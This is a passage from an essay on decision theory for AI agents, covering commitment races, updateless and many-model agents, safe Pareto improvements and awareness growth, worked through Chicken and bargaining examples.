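The result depends on keeping the outcome of the randomisation secret. If the normal predictor could foresee it, he would dare whenever she was going to swerve. The policy would then be worth −0.8 − 2p, or −1.4 at p = 0.3, and it would no longer have every model's support against a swerving default. It would also lack unanimous support against a daring default, because at p = 0.02 it would be worth −0.84, while always daring would be worth −0.2.

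Yudkowsky's method also needs a standard of fairness, which in his example is an even split. Kokotajlo's two AIs both had a policy of resisting unfair demands, and they fought because they disagreed about which demands were unfair. A critic of Yudkowsky's proposal suggested that an opponent could apply a similar policy to the standards themselves, punishing people according to how far their standard of fairness was from its own. Yudkowsky replied that he would refuse such an opponent's lopsided offers, and that he expected sufficiently intelligent agents not to play this way. The critic still saw no reason to expect most such agents to share that attitude.

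Wei Dai is less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and couldn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution should have. Kokotajlo accepts that agents worth calling rational would probably cope, but he worries that people may build AIs that don't, perhaps because simple consequence-based reasoning works well enough in most other situations.

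In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) offered a different reason for optimism. It argued that agents are under no real time pressure. On this view, an agent has to commit before it simulates its opponent closely enough to learn the opponent's commitment, but it can delay the simulation and think for as long as it likes. Neither side gains by threatening early, because neither sees the other's demand until it has made its own.

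The post adds a rule to keep mistakes from escalating. Suppose each side demands 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, then another half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51. The two sides end up with 47 percent each, a modest loss, but larger overlaps lead to much larger losses. By the same arithmetic, two demands of 60 percent would leave each side with 20 percent.

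Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to anyone who had made an unconditional demand without knowing about the exception. The agent would avoid some conflicts, apparently without encouraging anyone to make such demands. But if enough agents added the exception, those who committed blindly would win, and the race could return. The author kept the narrower claim that the rule would stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

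A year later, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AIs, still treated the problem as open. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. Each needs time to verify the other's commitment, so both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done.

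Suppose each AI can demand 60 percent of a resource or settle for 40 percent, and incompatible demands leave both with nothing. If c is the probability that the other AI has locked in 60, then demanding 60 is worth 60 × (1 − c). Two updateless AIs with c = 0.2 each expect 48 from the demand, so both lock it in and get nothing. Now suppose each AI instead uses several models, whose estimates of c range from 0.1 to 0.5. The demand is then worth between 30 and 54, so it beats settling under some models but not others. If both AIs settle by default, they take 40 each and leave a fifth of the resource unused. If both demand 60 by default, they again get nothing.

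Each updateless AI had a wrong prior about its twin, because it assigned a probability of only 0.2 to the twin doing exactly what it did. An AI that expected the other to reason the same way would have had a much higher c and would have settled. Soto likewise expects trouble mainly when agents start out thinking their opponents are likely to yield, and he isn't sure how common such priors would be.

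The research agenda proposes to make conflict less harmful without first deciding who should yield. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Suppose Alice and the predictor could agree to replace a real crash with one in which she would lose 3 instead of 10, while both went on choosing as if she would still lose 10. With a daring default, the change would cut her expected loss from 10p to 3p under every one of her models, so they could all agree to it even though they disagree about whether to dare. The agenda notes, however, that agents might have reasons not to take part, and that an early commitment could rule out such an agreement.

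### "Learn first, then decide"

If the problem is that agents commit while they know too little, they could first commit to learning more. At time zero, either agent can adopt the policy of finding out which type the predictor is, then daring against the normal type and swerving against the crazy one.

It works well when the opponent can't influence what the agent learns. Suppose that before the game Alice gets a report on the predictor's type that is right 90 percent of the time, and that the predictor knows its contents. Her policy is to dare if the report is "normal" and to swerve when dared if it is "crazy". She loses 0.1 on average against a normal predictor, because he dares whenever the report wrongly identifies him as crazy. She loses 1.9 on average against a crazy one, because she still crashes into one in ten. The policy is worth −0.1 − 1.8p, or −0.14 at p = 0.02, −0.19 at 0.05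 and −0.64 at 0.3. It beats both always daring and swerving at each of these values, so the updateless Alice adopts it, and so does the Alice with many models, whatever her default.

The predictor's own move is a much worse source of information. If Alice waits to see whether he dares and swerves if he does, she has in effect adopted the swerving policy, so the normal type will dare.

Most information about an opponent falls between these extremes. Suppose Alice's investigation always recognises a crazy predictor, but a normal one can pass himself off as crazy with probability f. Learning first is then worth −f × (1 − p) − p.

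| Policy | p = 0.02 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | −0.20 | −0.50 | −3.00 |
| Swerve if dared | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Learn first, f = 0.1 | −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.37 |
| Learn first, f = 0.3 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.51 |
| Learn first, f = 0.6 | −0.61 | −0.62 | −0.72 |

If normal predictors rarely succeed in passing as crazy, both agents learn first. At f = 0.3, the updateless Alice with p = 0.05 still learns first, but an Alice with many models and a daring default doesn't, because her most optimistic model blocks the change. At f = 0.6, the updateless Alice also prefers to dare without learning first. An Alice with many models and a swerving default learns first in all three cases. She was going to yield to normal predictors anyway, so she loses nothing more if some of them fool her.

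So both agents must still make some judgments early, even if they follow "learn first". The updateless agent needs a prior for f as well as for p, and must fix both before the investigation that might have corrected them. The agent with many models can leave f uncertain, but each of its models must still include an assumption about f. A single model in which opponents are very good at faking can keep a daring agent from ever investigating.

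A conditional promise has a similar problem. In the two-AI example, each AI could demand 60 percent unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. According to the agenda, each may expect the other to exploit this by making a high demand, and may therefore prefer to commit unconditionally. The commenter who compared crazy predictors with early committers raised much the same objection to any commitment that an agent can revoke. In standard Chicken, a driver who can take back a commitment to dare has a weaker threat than one who can't.

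The agent could also learn first by postponing time zero, so that it thinks and investigates before it fixes its prior or its set of models. Neither procedure has a rule for how long this should take, and a predictor can exploit the delay. If Alice sets time zero after she has seen the predictor dare, she compares a sure loss of 10 from daring with a sure loss of 1 from swerving. She then swerves whether she has one prior or many, and a normal predictor who foresees this will dare.

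## Can an opponent gain by committing first?

A normal predictor dares against a hesitant Alice because he foresees that she will swerve, so a different policy could have changed his choice. A driver who has already thrown out his steering wheel looks the same to Alice, but he would have dared whatever her policy was. If she has thrown out her wheel too, neither of them can avoid the crash.

Being predictable is therefore different from being bound. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* defines commitment broadly enough to include an agent whose future actions are transparent to others. It uses "commitment mechanism" for a device that visibly binds an agent, such as the discarded steering wheel. An updateless agent can be committed in the broad sense without such a device. The Center on Long-Term Risk sets this distinction aside in its agenda and counts resolving to follow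 updateless decision theory as a commitment in itself.

### An opponent who predicts the agent

Suppose an agent and an opponent split a resource worth 10 evenly, so each has 5. The opponent can seize 3 of the agent's 5, which leaves the agent with 2 and the opponent with 8. If the agent resists, it recovers its 5 with probability s and otherwise ends up with nothing. Either way, the opponent loses 4 in the fight. If the agent is certain to resist, the opponent's expected payoff from seizing is 5s + 10(1 − s) − 4, or 6 − 5s, which is less than the 5 it gets from an even split whenever s is above 0.2.

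An opponent who can predict the agent's policy leaves the agent alone if it would resist and takes from it if it would accept. For any s above 0.2, a policy of resisting is worth 5 to the agent and accepting is worth 2, so an updateless agent resists and never has to fight. The opponent acts first, but he has to adapt to a policy he can't change. An agent with many models does just as well if, in all of them, the opponent predicts accurately and s is above 0.2.

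An agent that updates and puts s at 0.35 does badly here. After a seizure, fighting is worth 1.75 and accepting is worth 2, so it accepts, and an opponent who foresees this seizes and gains 3. An updateless agent with the same prior avoids this only if the opponent knows that it is updateless. If updating agents can pass themselves off as updateless, the opponent may decide to seize whatever kind of agent it seems to face.

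### A seizure that changes the default

Now suppose s ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 across the agent's models. After a seizure, resisting is worth between 1.5 and 4, depending on the model, while accepting is worth 2. Neither option is better under every model, so the agent follows its default. If it has no plan for seizures and its default is to leave things as they are, it accepts the seizure and gets 2.

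Leaving things as they were gave the agent 5 before the seizure, but now that default lets the opponent keep his gain. He only has to leave the agent enough that fighting is worse under at least one of its models, which with these figures means anything above 1.5. An agent that updates and has a single prior of 0.55, the midpoint of the range, would fight if left with less than 2.75. An opponent can therefore safely take more from an agent with a wider range.

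Judging whole policies in advance can prevent this. Let d be the probability that a policy of resisting any seizure deters the opponent, and assume that he always seizes from an agent that would accept. The two policies are then worth:

EU(resist) = 5d + 5s(1 − d)

EU(accept) = 2

| Chance of deterrence | Resist, s = 0.3 | Resist, s = 0.35 | Resist, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 4.00 |
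| d = 0.1 | 1.85 | 2.08 | 4.10 |
| d = 0.2 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 4.20 |
| d = 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.38 | 4.50 |

Under the most pessimistic model, where s is 0.3, resisting beats accepting once d is above 1/7, or about 0.143. Less deterrence is enough under the other models, so if d is above 1/7 in all of them, resisting beats accepting under every model. An updateless agent with a prior of 0.35 resists once d is above 1/13, or about 0.077. At d = 0.1, the updateless agent therefore resists, while the agent with many models accepts.

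That gap comes from the pessimistic model's veto. An updateless agent whose prior for s was 0.3 would also need d to be above 1/7. Applying the unanimity test before the seizure protects the agent with many models, because the winning policy becomes its default and the opponent can't then change that default by seizing something.

### Threats when preferences have gaps

Suppose the agent has adopted the policy of resisting, and the opponent seizes its share anyway. If s is 0.35, fighting is now worth 0.25 less than accepting, so an agent with a single prior will carry out its threat only if it is updateless or has bound itself. An agent whose models range from 0.3 to 0.8 has no preference between fighting and accepting. It can fight without going against its preferences, and it will fight if the policy it adopted has become its default.

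For a player with gaps like these, a natural definition counts a strategy as a best response if the player prefers no alternative to it. The gaps create additional best responses, and often additional equilibria. After a seizure, fighting and accepting are both best responses for the agent with many models, so there are two stable outcomes. In one, the opponent seizes and the agent accepts. In the other, the opponent holds back because the agent would fight. Both satisfy subgame perfection, the requirement that ruled out Alice's threat to hunt Bob down. If s were exactly 0.35, only the outcome with the seizure would remain, and if s were exactly 0.55, only the outcome without the seizure would.

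So an agent with many models can sometimes make a credible threat that an updating agent with one prior can't. But the agent's preferences permit either response, so the opponent can't infer the threat from them. He has to know the agent's default, and if he guesses wrong, they fight. The advantage also disappears if the agent's range is too narrow. With s between 0.3 and 0.38, accepting is better under every model once the seizure has happened, so the agent would have to act against all its models to resist, as it would to pay Omega after tails.

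### An opponent who is already bound

If the opponent committed to seizing, and did so before the agent had any policy and without predicting what that policy would be, then d is 0 and resisting is worth only the value of the fight itself. An updateless agent with a prior of 0.35 accepts the 2, and so does an agent with many models whose default is to accept.

An agent choosing at time zero may not know whether it will meet such an opponent. Suppose a fraction b of opponents have bound themselves blindly, and a policy of resisting deters each of the others half the time, so the overall chance of deterrence is (1 − b)/2. Resisting is the better policy under all the models if b is below 5/7, or about 0.71, and the updateless agent with a prior of 0.35 resists if b is below about 0.85. An agent that adopts the policy on either basis also fights the opponents who were never going to back down.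 Under the most pessimistic model, it loses an average of 0.5 in each of those fights, and it accepts these losses in order to deter the other opponents.

The opponent also takes a gamble when he binds himself blindly. He gets 8 from an agent that accepts and 6 − 5s from one that resists, compared with 5 if he leaves the split alone. If s is 0.3, he gains on average when more than one in seven of the agents he might meet would accept. If s is 0.8, he needs more than half to accept. An agent that resists can't undo a commitment the opponent has already made, but he has less reason to make one if resisting is common.

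Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, argue that a player who commits first often can't assume that the others will choose their best response to that commitment. In the ultimatum game, standard theory predicts that the second player will accept almost nothing, yet people in experiments often settle on an equal split. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that anger at unfair treatment may work as a commitment, and that a reputation for resisting coercion can also be worth having. A first mover may therefore face an opponent who was already committed before the game began.

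### Two commitments that collide

A reputation for not yielding is less useful when the opponent has one too. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this with programs that can read each other's code. Two people ask AI assistants to schedule a meeting, which takes place only if both assistants pick the same slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

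Each person expects the other to submit a flexible program, which requests its owner's favourite slot unless it detects that the opposing program will never accept that slot. The best reply is a program that always requests its owner's favourite slot, so both people submit one and they never meet. Neither person moved first. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium because each program was the best choice given its owner's beliefs, which need not be accurate.

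Let q be an agent's prior probability that the other program is inflexible. Always insisting on one's own slot is worth 3(1 − q) and always going to the other's slot is worth 1, so an updateless agent insists if q is below 2/3. Two such agents collide if both their priors are below 2/3, however carefully each has reasoned. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even arbitrarily capable agents might have different priors, or different ways of reasoning with limited computing power.

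With many models, the result again depends on the default. Suppose both agents' models put q between 0.2 and 0.9, so that neither agent's models all favour insisting. If both agents insist by default, they miss each other. They also miss each other if each goes to the other's favourite slot by default, because the first waits at slot 2 and the second at slot 1. Each had expected a sure payoff of 1, since none of its models included an opponent as accommodating as itself. Mutual caution is therefore no better than mutual insistence here, whereas in Chicken it prevents a crash.

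### Changing the game instead of the demands

Safe Pareto improvements, such as the milder crash that all of Alice's models could support, reduce these losses without settling who should yield. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or give way, with or without an army. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both will have one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own, and neither parliament can say how likely a war is.

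The parliaments can tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. Each parliament gives these instructions on the condition that the other does the same. The commissions now face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now make conflicting demands without armies.

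The argument rests on two assumptions about the commissions. They never choose an option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer then define a safe Pareto improvement as a new game that satisfies:

uᵢ(outcome of the new game) ≥ uᵢ(outcome of the original game), with certainty, for every player i

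A commitment that benefits everyone doesn't require everyone to take part. In one example, a robot would steal from a shared resource, so another robot guards it closely, which leaves both owners worse off. The first robot's owner can commit it not to steal, which makes the guarding unnecessary. But the robots are also bargaining over which of two projects to pursue, and this commitment might affect the outcome. So the owner also instructs the robot to value the projects in the same proportions as it would have without the commitment. Both owners gain from this first commitment, so the second has no reason to retaliate.

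### The same test as unanimity?

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a version of Chicken that makes it easy to compare this condition with ex ante unanimity. The drivers first write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, then carry out a joint commitment that depends on what they wrote. This can involve payments between them and an extra move that neither would normally use. The commitment halves every payoff from the original game, then adds 2.5.

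| What the two drivers choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In both games, a driver who thinks the other will dare with probability x should dare if x is below 1/6 and swerve if x is higher. Suppose a driver's models put x between 0.05 and 0.3. Daring is then best under some models and swerving under others. But at 0.05 the best choice is worth 4.3 in the original game and 4.65 with slips, and at 0.3 it is worth 2.4 in the original game and 3.7 with slips. Under every model, the driver does better with slips than with the default of playing the original game.

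Oesterheld and Conitzer say that their players face Knightian uncertainty, the same kind that led Bewley to let any one probability distribution rule out a change. Their condition is stricter than Bewley's because the new game must be at least as good for every player in every outcome. Its expected utility is then at least as high under every possible distribution over outcomes. In effect, each player applies the unanimity test with the widest possible set of models, including those that assign all probability to a single outcome. Ties are allowed, so the change can pass even if it leaves expected utility the same under a model that rules out conflict.

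Another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games shows what the stricter condition rules out. Suppose two delegates will reach an outcome worth either 4 to the first player and 0 to the second, or the reverse. The players could instead agree on 3 each. That isn't a safe improvement, since whoever would have won gets 1 less. But a player would endorse it if their chance of winning is below 3/4 in all of their models. Two players with moderately wide sets of models can therefore agree to some changes that aren't safe improvements, while a player who is confident of winning will refuse.

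The condition also depends on the two games being played alike. If a driver expects the other to dare 5 percent of the time in real Chicken but more than 10 percent of the time on paper, where a clash does less harm, the original game is better for that driver. A single model with that expectation could veto the slips. So the improvement is safe whatever a driver believes about who will dare, but it may not be if the driver believes the change itself makes people bolder.

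Players who assign no probabilities can even profit by trading with someone who does. In a simpler version of Chicken, the drivers' payoffs total −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the drivers sell a security beforehand. If both then write "dare", they avoid the crash and pay the security's holder the difference of 24, so each still ends up with −9. A buyer who thinks each driver will write "dare" one time in six should pay up to 2/3 for the security. If the drivers split that price, each gains 1/3 under every model, while the buyer is making an ordinary bet and can lose.

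### Who agrees to a safe improvement?

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether agents that do have priors would choose such improvements individually. In their proposal, each player's program works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same replacement, they adopt it. Otherwise they follow their original programs. For example, the two inflexible scheduling programs could both propose slot 3.

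If a player is certain that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate, adding a renegotiation step can't lower the player's expected utility, because any agreed replacement is at least as good as the original outcome and nothing changes if none is agreed. Each player's expected utility is calculated from their own prior, so the result applies to two updateless agents whose priors disagree. It should also extend to an agent with many models, as long as the assumption about punishment holds in all of them.

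The players still have to agree on a replacement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia could choose between two ways of avoiding war, one of which lets Aliceland annex the desert whenever both demand it. Aliceland prefers that one and Bobbesia prefers the other. Even a single player may be unable to choose between an improvement that mainly makes war less harmful and one that mainly improves the other outcomes, because which is better depends on how likely war is. Both improvements rank above the original game but neither ranks above the other, so the ordering of games is incomplete, like the preferences of an agent with many models. Policies that pass ex ante unanimity can be unranked in the same way.

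Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can go along with whichever safe improvement the others want. DiGiovanni and colleagues give a firmer guarantee, using programs that announce sets of acceptable replacements and choose from the overlap. Under similar assumptions about punishment, each player is willing to include enough options that everyone gets at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. For the scheduling assistants, that minimum is 1 each, the same as giving in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can still fail to agree on anything better.

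More options can make agreement harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common, but it also tended to make bargaining over which one to adopt harder, because the players could use payments to shift the gains between them.

A larger worry is that making conflict less damaging will invite more of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes agents that agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the seizure example, a simulated fight would give the agent the same chance s of recovering its 5, but the opponent would no longer lose 4 by fighting. He would then expect 10 − 5s from seizing, which is at least 6 for every s in the agent's range. An opponent who had been leaving a known resister alone would now have a reason to seize,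 and the agent's expected payoff would fall from 5 to as little as 1.5.

The improvement is safe only if the opponent goes on acting as if he would still lose 4 in a fight. One version of this requirement, which the agenda calls participation independence, is that an agent's demands must be the same as they would have been if the other side had refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence, which sounds stronger, requires the demands to match what the agent would have asked for had it known of the refusal in advance. An AI that demands 60 percent whether or not its counterpart takes part meets the first condition. It still fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known that the counterpart would refuse. The agenda leaves open whether counterparts need to insist on the second condition.

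The results of DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that both sides choose their programs independently, so they leave open what happens when one side commits first. Unpublished work at the center suggests that the main argument may not need this assumption, but the researchers have not yet checked it carefully. Timing could matter even for commitments that are meant to prevent conflict. One proposal is a surrogate goal, a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that any threats will target something harmless. This arguably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. If so, an agent that first commits to resisting every seizure may have given up a less damaging way to protect itself.

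## What happens when a possibility was missing from every model?

An agent can't weigh a surrogate goal against other ways of discouraging threats if it has never thought of surrogate goals. It may adopt the best policy it can find, then think of something that would have changed its choice. Macé and colleagues call this awareness growth, and give the example of someone who discovers a crucial rule halfway through a board game. The earlier an agent commits, the less time it has had to think, and the more likely it is to make such a discovery afterwards.

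### Uncertain or unaware

When Alice knew about both types of predictor, she was uncertain which one she would meet and gave the crazy type a probability p. Suppose instead that the crazy type has never occurred to her. She then assigns it no probability, not even zero.

She believes that every predictor is normal, and that a normal predictor who foresees that she will dare always swerves. If the predictor dares anyway, she has seen an event she gave a probability of zero. She can't use Bayes' rule to update her beliefs on that event, because she would have to divide by zero.

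*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) proves that, in its model, what an agent knows and believes doesn't determine what the agent is aware of. Two agents can know and believe exactly the same things even though only one has considered every possibility. The economist Piermont argues that unawareness also produces patterns of choice that no model of uncertainty can reproduce, however complex.

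As a precaution, an agent can reserve some probability for "everything I have thought of is wrong". A commenter on Macé and colleagues' post argued that an agent that knows its model is imperfect should simply be more conservative, which amounts to having a different prior. The reply was that Alice should include such a catch-all, but she still has to decide what to do once a specific new possibility occurs to her.

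For example, suppose she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.08 and guesses that, if it is true, her payoff will be −10 from daring and −1 from swerving. Always daring is then worth −0.8, which is better than −1, so she commits to it. If she later thinks of the crazy type and decides that it should have had a probability of 0.15 all along, always daring is worth −1.5. Including a catch-all doesn't settle which of these two figures she should act on.

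### Closed and open minds

A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its plan. It is consistent, but it can't correct a plan that left out something important. Sometimes it can't follow the plan at all, for example when the newly discovered rule of the board game forbids the planned move. Macé and colleagues suggest that it could then pick the closest policy still possible, or make an exception and be open-minded.

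An open-mindedly updateless agent revises its prior whenever its awareness grows. It adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at time zero, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the best policy under that prior that is consistent with its past actions. This differs from Bayesian updating because the agent doesn't treat its observations as evidence about which possibility is true.

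Macé and colleagues define two versions of open-mindedness. The advance-optimal agent always adopts the best policy under its revised prior. The unexploitable agent does the same unless the change would let an opponent exploit it, in which case it stays with the policies it found acceptable before. If the vaccine laboratory's virologists discovered a third strain, both versions would revise the research plan, because no opponent gains when the laboratory considers a new possibility. The two versions behave differently when someone profits from changing the agent's mind.

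### Chicken with an unforeseen type

Alice is at first aware only of the normal predictor. She expects to lose nothing if she always dares and 1 if she swerves when dared, so she adopts the policy of always daring. The example assumes that the crazy type will occur to her if she sees the predictor dare, and it leaves out other explanations that might occur to her, such as that her eyes have deceived her. The predictor has known about both types from the start.

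The normal predictor foresees what Alice would do if a dare made her think of the crazy type. If she would still dare, he swerves, and she never thinks of that type. If she would swerve, he dares to make her think of it.

The payoffs are unchanged, so the advance-optimal Alice swerves if her revised p is above 0.1. If she divided her probability equally between the two types, p would be 0.5 and she would swerve. Macé and colleagues call that method unrealistic and suggest that she instead consider how evolution, or some similar process, might have shaped the predictors she could meet. If this led her to a p of 0.03, she would keep daring and crash into any crazy predictor she met.

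| Kind of updatelessness | If the revised p is 0.03 | If the revised p is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dare | Dare |
| Open-minded, advance-optimal | Dare | Swerve |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | Dare | Dare |

At p = 0.3, swerving has an expected payoff of −1 and daring −3, so swerving is optimal. But against the normal predictor, who brought the crazy type to Alice's attention, swerving loses 1 and daring loses nothing. The predictor can therefore exploit Alice if she follows the optimal policy. To prevent this, she has to follow a policy that is worse by 2 under her own revised prior.

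The same conflict arises whenever an opponent can make the agent aware of something that changes its mind in his favour, and this change hurts the agent in the futures where he does so but is still the better policy on average over all possible futures.

Randomising can prevent the conflict at lower values of p. If Alice dares back slightly more than one time in ten and the normal predictor can't foresee the outcome, he swerves, and the policy is worth about −1.9p. Until p reaches about 0.53, this policy is better than swerving and gives the normal predictor nothing. Above that point, she again has to choose between optimality and safety from exploitation.

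Macé and colleagues prefer the advance-optimal version because they think the other version gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice accepts her revised prior and doesn't want a policy that does worse under it, she has to accept that some opponents will sometimes exploit her.

They also list reasons why an advance-optimal agent might want to close its mind. Staying open-minded might take too much computation, or might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse. Other agents might also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

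### Can opponents steer what an agent thinks of?

Kokotajlo, whose post on commitment races helped motivate this work, objected in the comments that open-mindedness doesn't end the race if agents can influence each other's awareness. An opponent who recognises an open-minded agent can threaten it in a way it had never imagined. The agent then revises its prior to include opponents who make such threats, and may decide to give in. Opponents therefore still have a reason to commit early to behaviour that nobody expects.

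The reply was that a fully aware Alice would do no better. If she had known about crazy predictors from the start and thought them likely enough, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited this. On this view, open-mindedness gives opponents a reason to tell the agent only about things it would have wanted to know at time zero. It also makes further thought less dangerous, because an agent that committed early is no longer bound by its less aware judgement.

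This reply seems right if Alice becomes aware of every possibility. But an opponent can choose which possibilities to reveal. Suppose Alice would give the crazy type a probability of 0.3 on first thinking of it, but only 0.05 if she also realised that most crazy predictors have already died in crashes. A normal predictor would want her to have only the first thought, because with both thoughts or neither, she would dare and he would swerve.

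Kokotajlo also distrusted the idea of reconstructing a prior. Alice would have to set aside everything she has observed while keeping everything she has worked out by reasoning, and the two may not separate cleanly. She might first think of a mathematical proposition when she sees its proof, and nobody knows what probability she should have given it beforehand. The reply was that this is a problem, but one shared by every decision theory that needs priors over logical facts.

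### Which prior should Alice have had?

The best-known rule for revising beliefs after awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, states it as a condition on ratios:

c′(X) / c′(Y) = c(X) / c(Y)

Here c gives the agent's probabilities before its awareness grows, c′ gives them afterwards, and X and Y are possibilities it already knew about. The agent must have learned nothing else in between. Suppose Alice thought that a predictor was a local with probability 0.75 and a visitor with probability 0.25, and assumed that both kinds were normal. If she now gives the crazy type 0.2, the rule splits the other 0.8 in the same proportions, into 0.6 and 0.2. But the rule doesn't determine how much probability she should give the crazy type, and her choice in Chicken depends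 on that.

The rule also fails in some cases where it does give an answer. The philosopher Anna Mahtani imagines that you are staying with a friend, Bob, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is either the landlord or Bob, and that each is equally likely. Bob is a tenant, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both have a probability of one half. It then occurs to you that the flat may have another tenant. If the ratio of those two probabilities has to stay at one, the probability that the other tenant is singing has to be zero.

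Pettigrew adds an example about a friend, Jan, who might be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You know nothing relevant, so you give each view a probability of one third. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four views a probability of one quarter, since you would have done that if you had known about all four at the start. "Liberal" is then twice as probable as "conservative", although they were equally probable before.

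An open-minded agent is supposed to reason just as you did about Jan, so reverse Bayesianism can't be its general rule. Pettigrew also takes six arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating and applies them to awareness growth. They support three different norms, including one that permits any new probabilities and another that is implausibly strict. He concludes that reason constrains our response to awareness growth much less than our response to evidence.

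Keeping the old ratios can also cause problems when an opponent controls what the agent becomes aware of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a buyer who may not have thought of every type of seller. It notes that an opponent may reveal new possibilities strategically. An agent that keeps the old ratios could then believe in types of opponent that would have had no reason to reveal what this one did. The paper therefore applies the rule only to types that the agent can't rule out once its awareness has grown.

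### Learning which prior to use

An updateless agent may need to revise its prior even if nothing was missing from it. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski (2024) imagines that Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100, each time because of the same coin toss, which landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week to someone who would pay on tails. An updateless agent that can afford the payments keeps making them forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, though several commenters said they would happily go on paying.

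In another example, which works like No-mega, the agent's prior gives a probability of one half to Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave like an updating agent. An updateless agent with this prior refuses to pay Omega on Earth, however much evidence it has that it is on Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn, and a broad prior is likely to contain many such worlds. When a commenter pointed out that other imaginary worlds would reward the opposite behaviour, Demski agreed that the essay had overstated the problem, but didn't expect the rewards to cancel exactly.

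One remedy is for the agent to be updateless only about recent observations. At any time, it would use a prior updated on everything it had seen up to some earlier date, and that date would keep moving forward. Such an agent could pay Omega at first but would eventually stop. Demski offers this as an illustration and doesn't claim that rationality requires it.

The essay's main argument concerns an AI that is meant to use its designers' prior. Suppose the designers have narrowed that prior to two candidates, and using one would be catastrophic by the standard of the other. They would want the AI to find out which is correct and drop the other. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

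A reader answered that an ordinary updateless AI would already do this. If one envelope holds $100, the other costs $10,000, and a long computation reveals which is which, the best policy is to run the computation and follow the result. *Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in 2025, describes a case where this answer fails. An AI considers two hypotheses equally likely, that humans value rainbows and that they value puppies, and it will find out which is true within seconds. But under each hypothesis, the value of a policy also depends on what the AI would have made if the other hypothesis had been true.

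| Policy | Value if humans value rainbows | Value if humans value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make whichever humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless AI makes rainbows even after it discovers that humans value puppies. A commenter thought this was the right answer if the hypotheses really give both worlds equal weight. Demski replied that making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe if our true values turned out to be about puppies.

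Demski's solution treats the choice of policy as a bargain among the hypotheses. If no bargain is reached, the AI does what an updating agent would do, which here means making whatever humans value. It departs from that default only if the change is no worse under any hypothesis, and it picks the policy with the largest product of gains across the hypotheses. Under the puppy hypothesis, always making rainbows would be worth 90 less than the default, so the AI keeps its default.

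This condition is close to ex ante unanimity and has a similar problem when the set of hypotheses is very broad. If two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, any change that helps one hurts the other. A change that affects neither gives each a gain of zero, which makes the product zero, the same as for the default. Strict unanimity has the same problem with ties. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no change can benefit some without hurting others. Demski suggests that the AI might then need the agreement of only a "winning coalition", chosen so that it very probably includes human values.

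Another objection to any departure from updatelessness is that the agent will want to turn itself into one that never updates. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results on when several versions of updateless decision theory do leave themselves unchanged.

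### Adding models to the set

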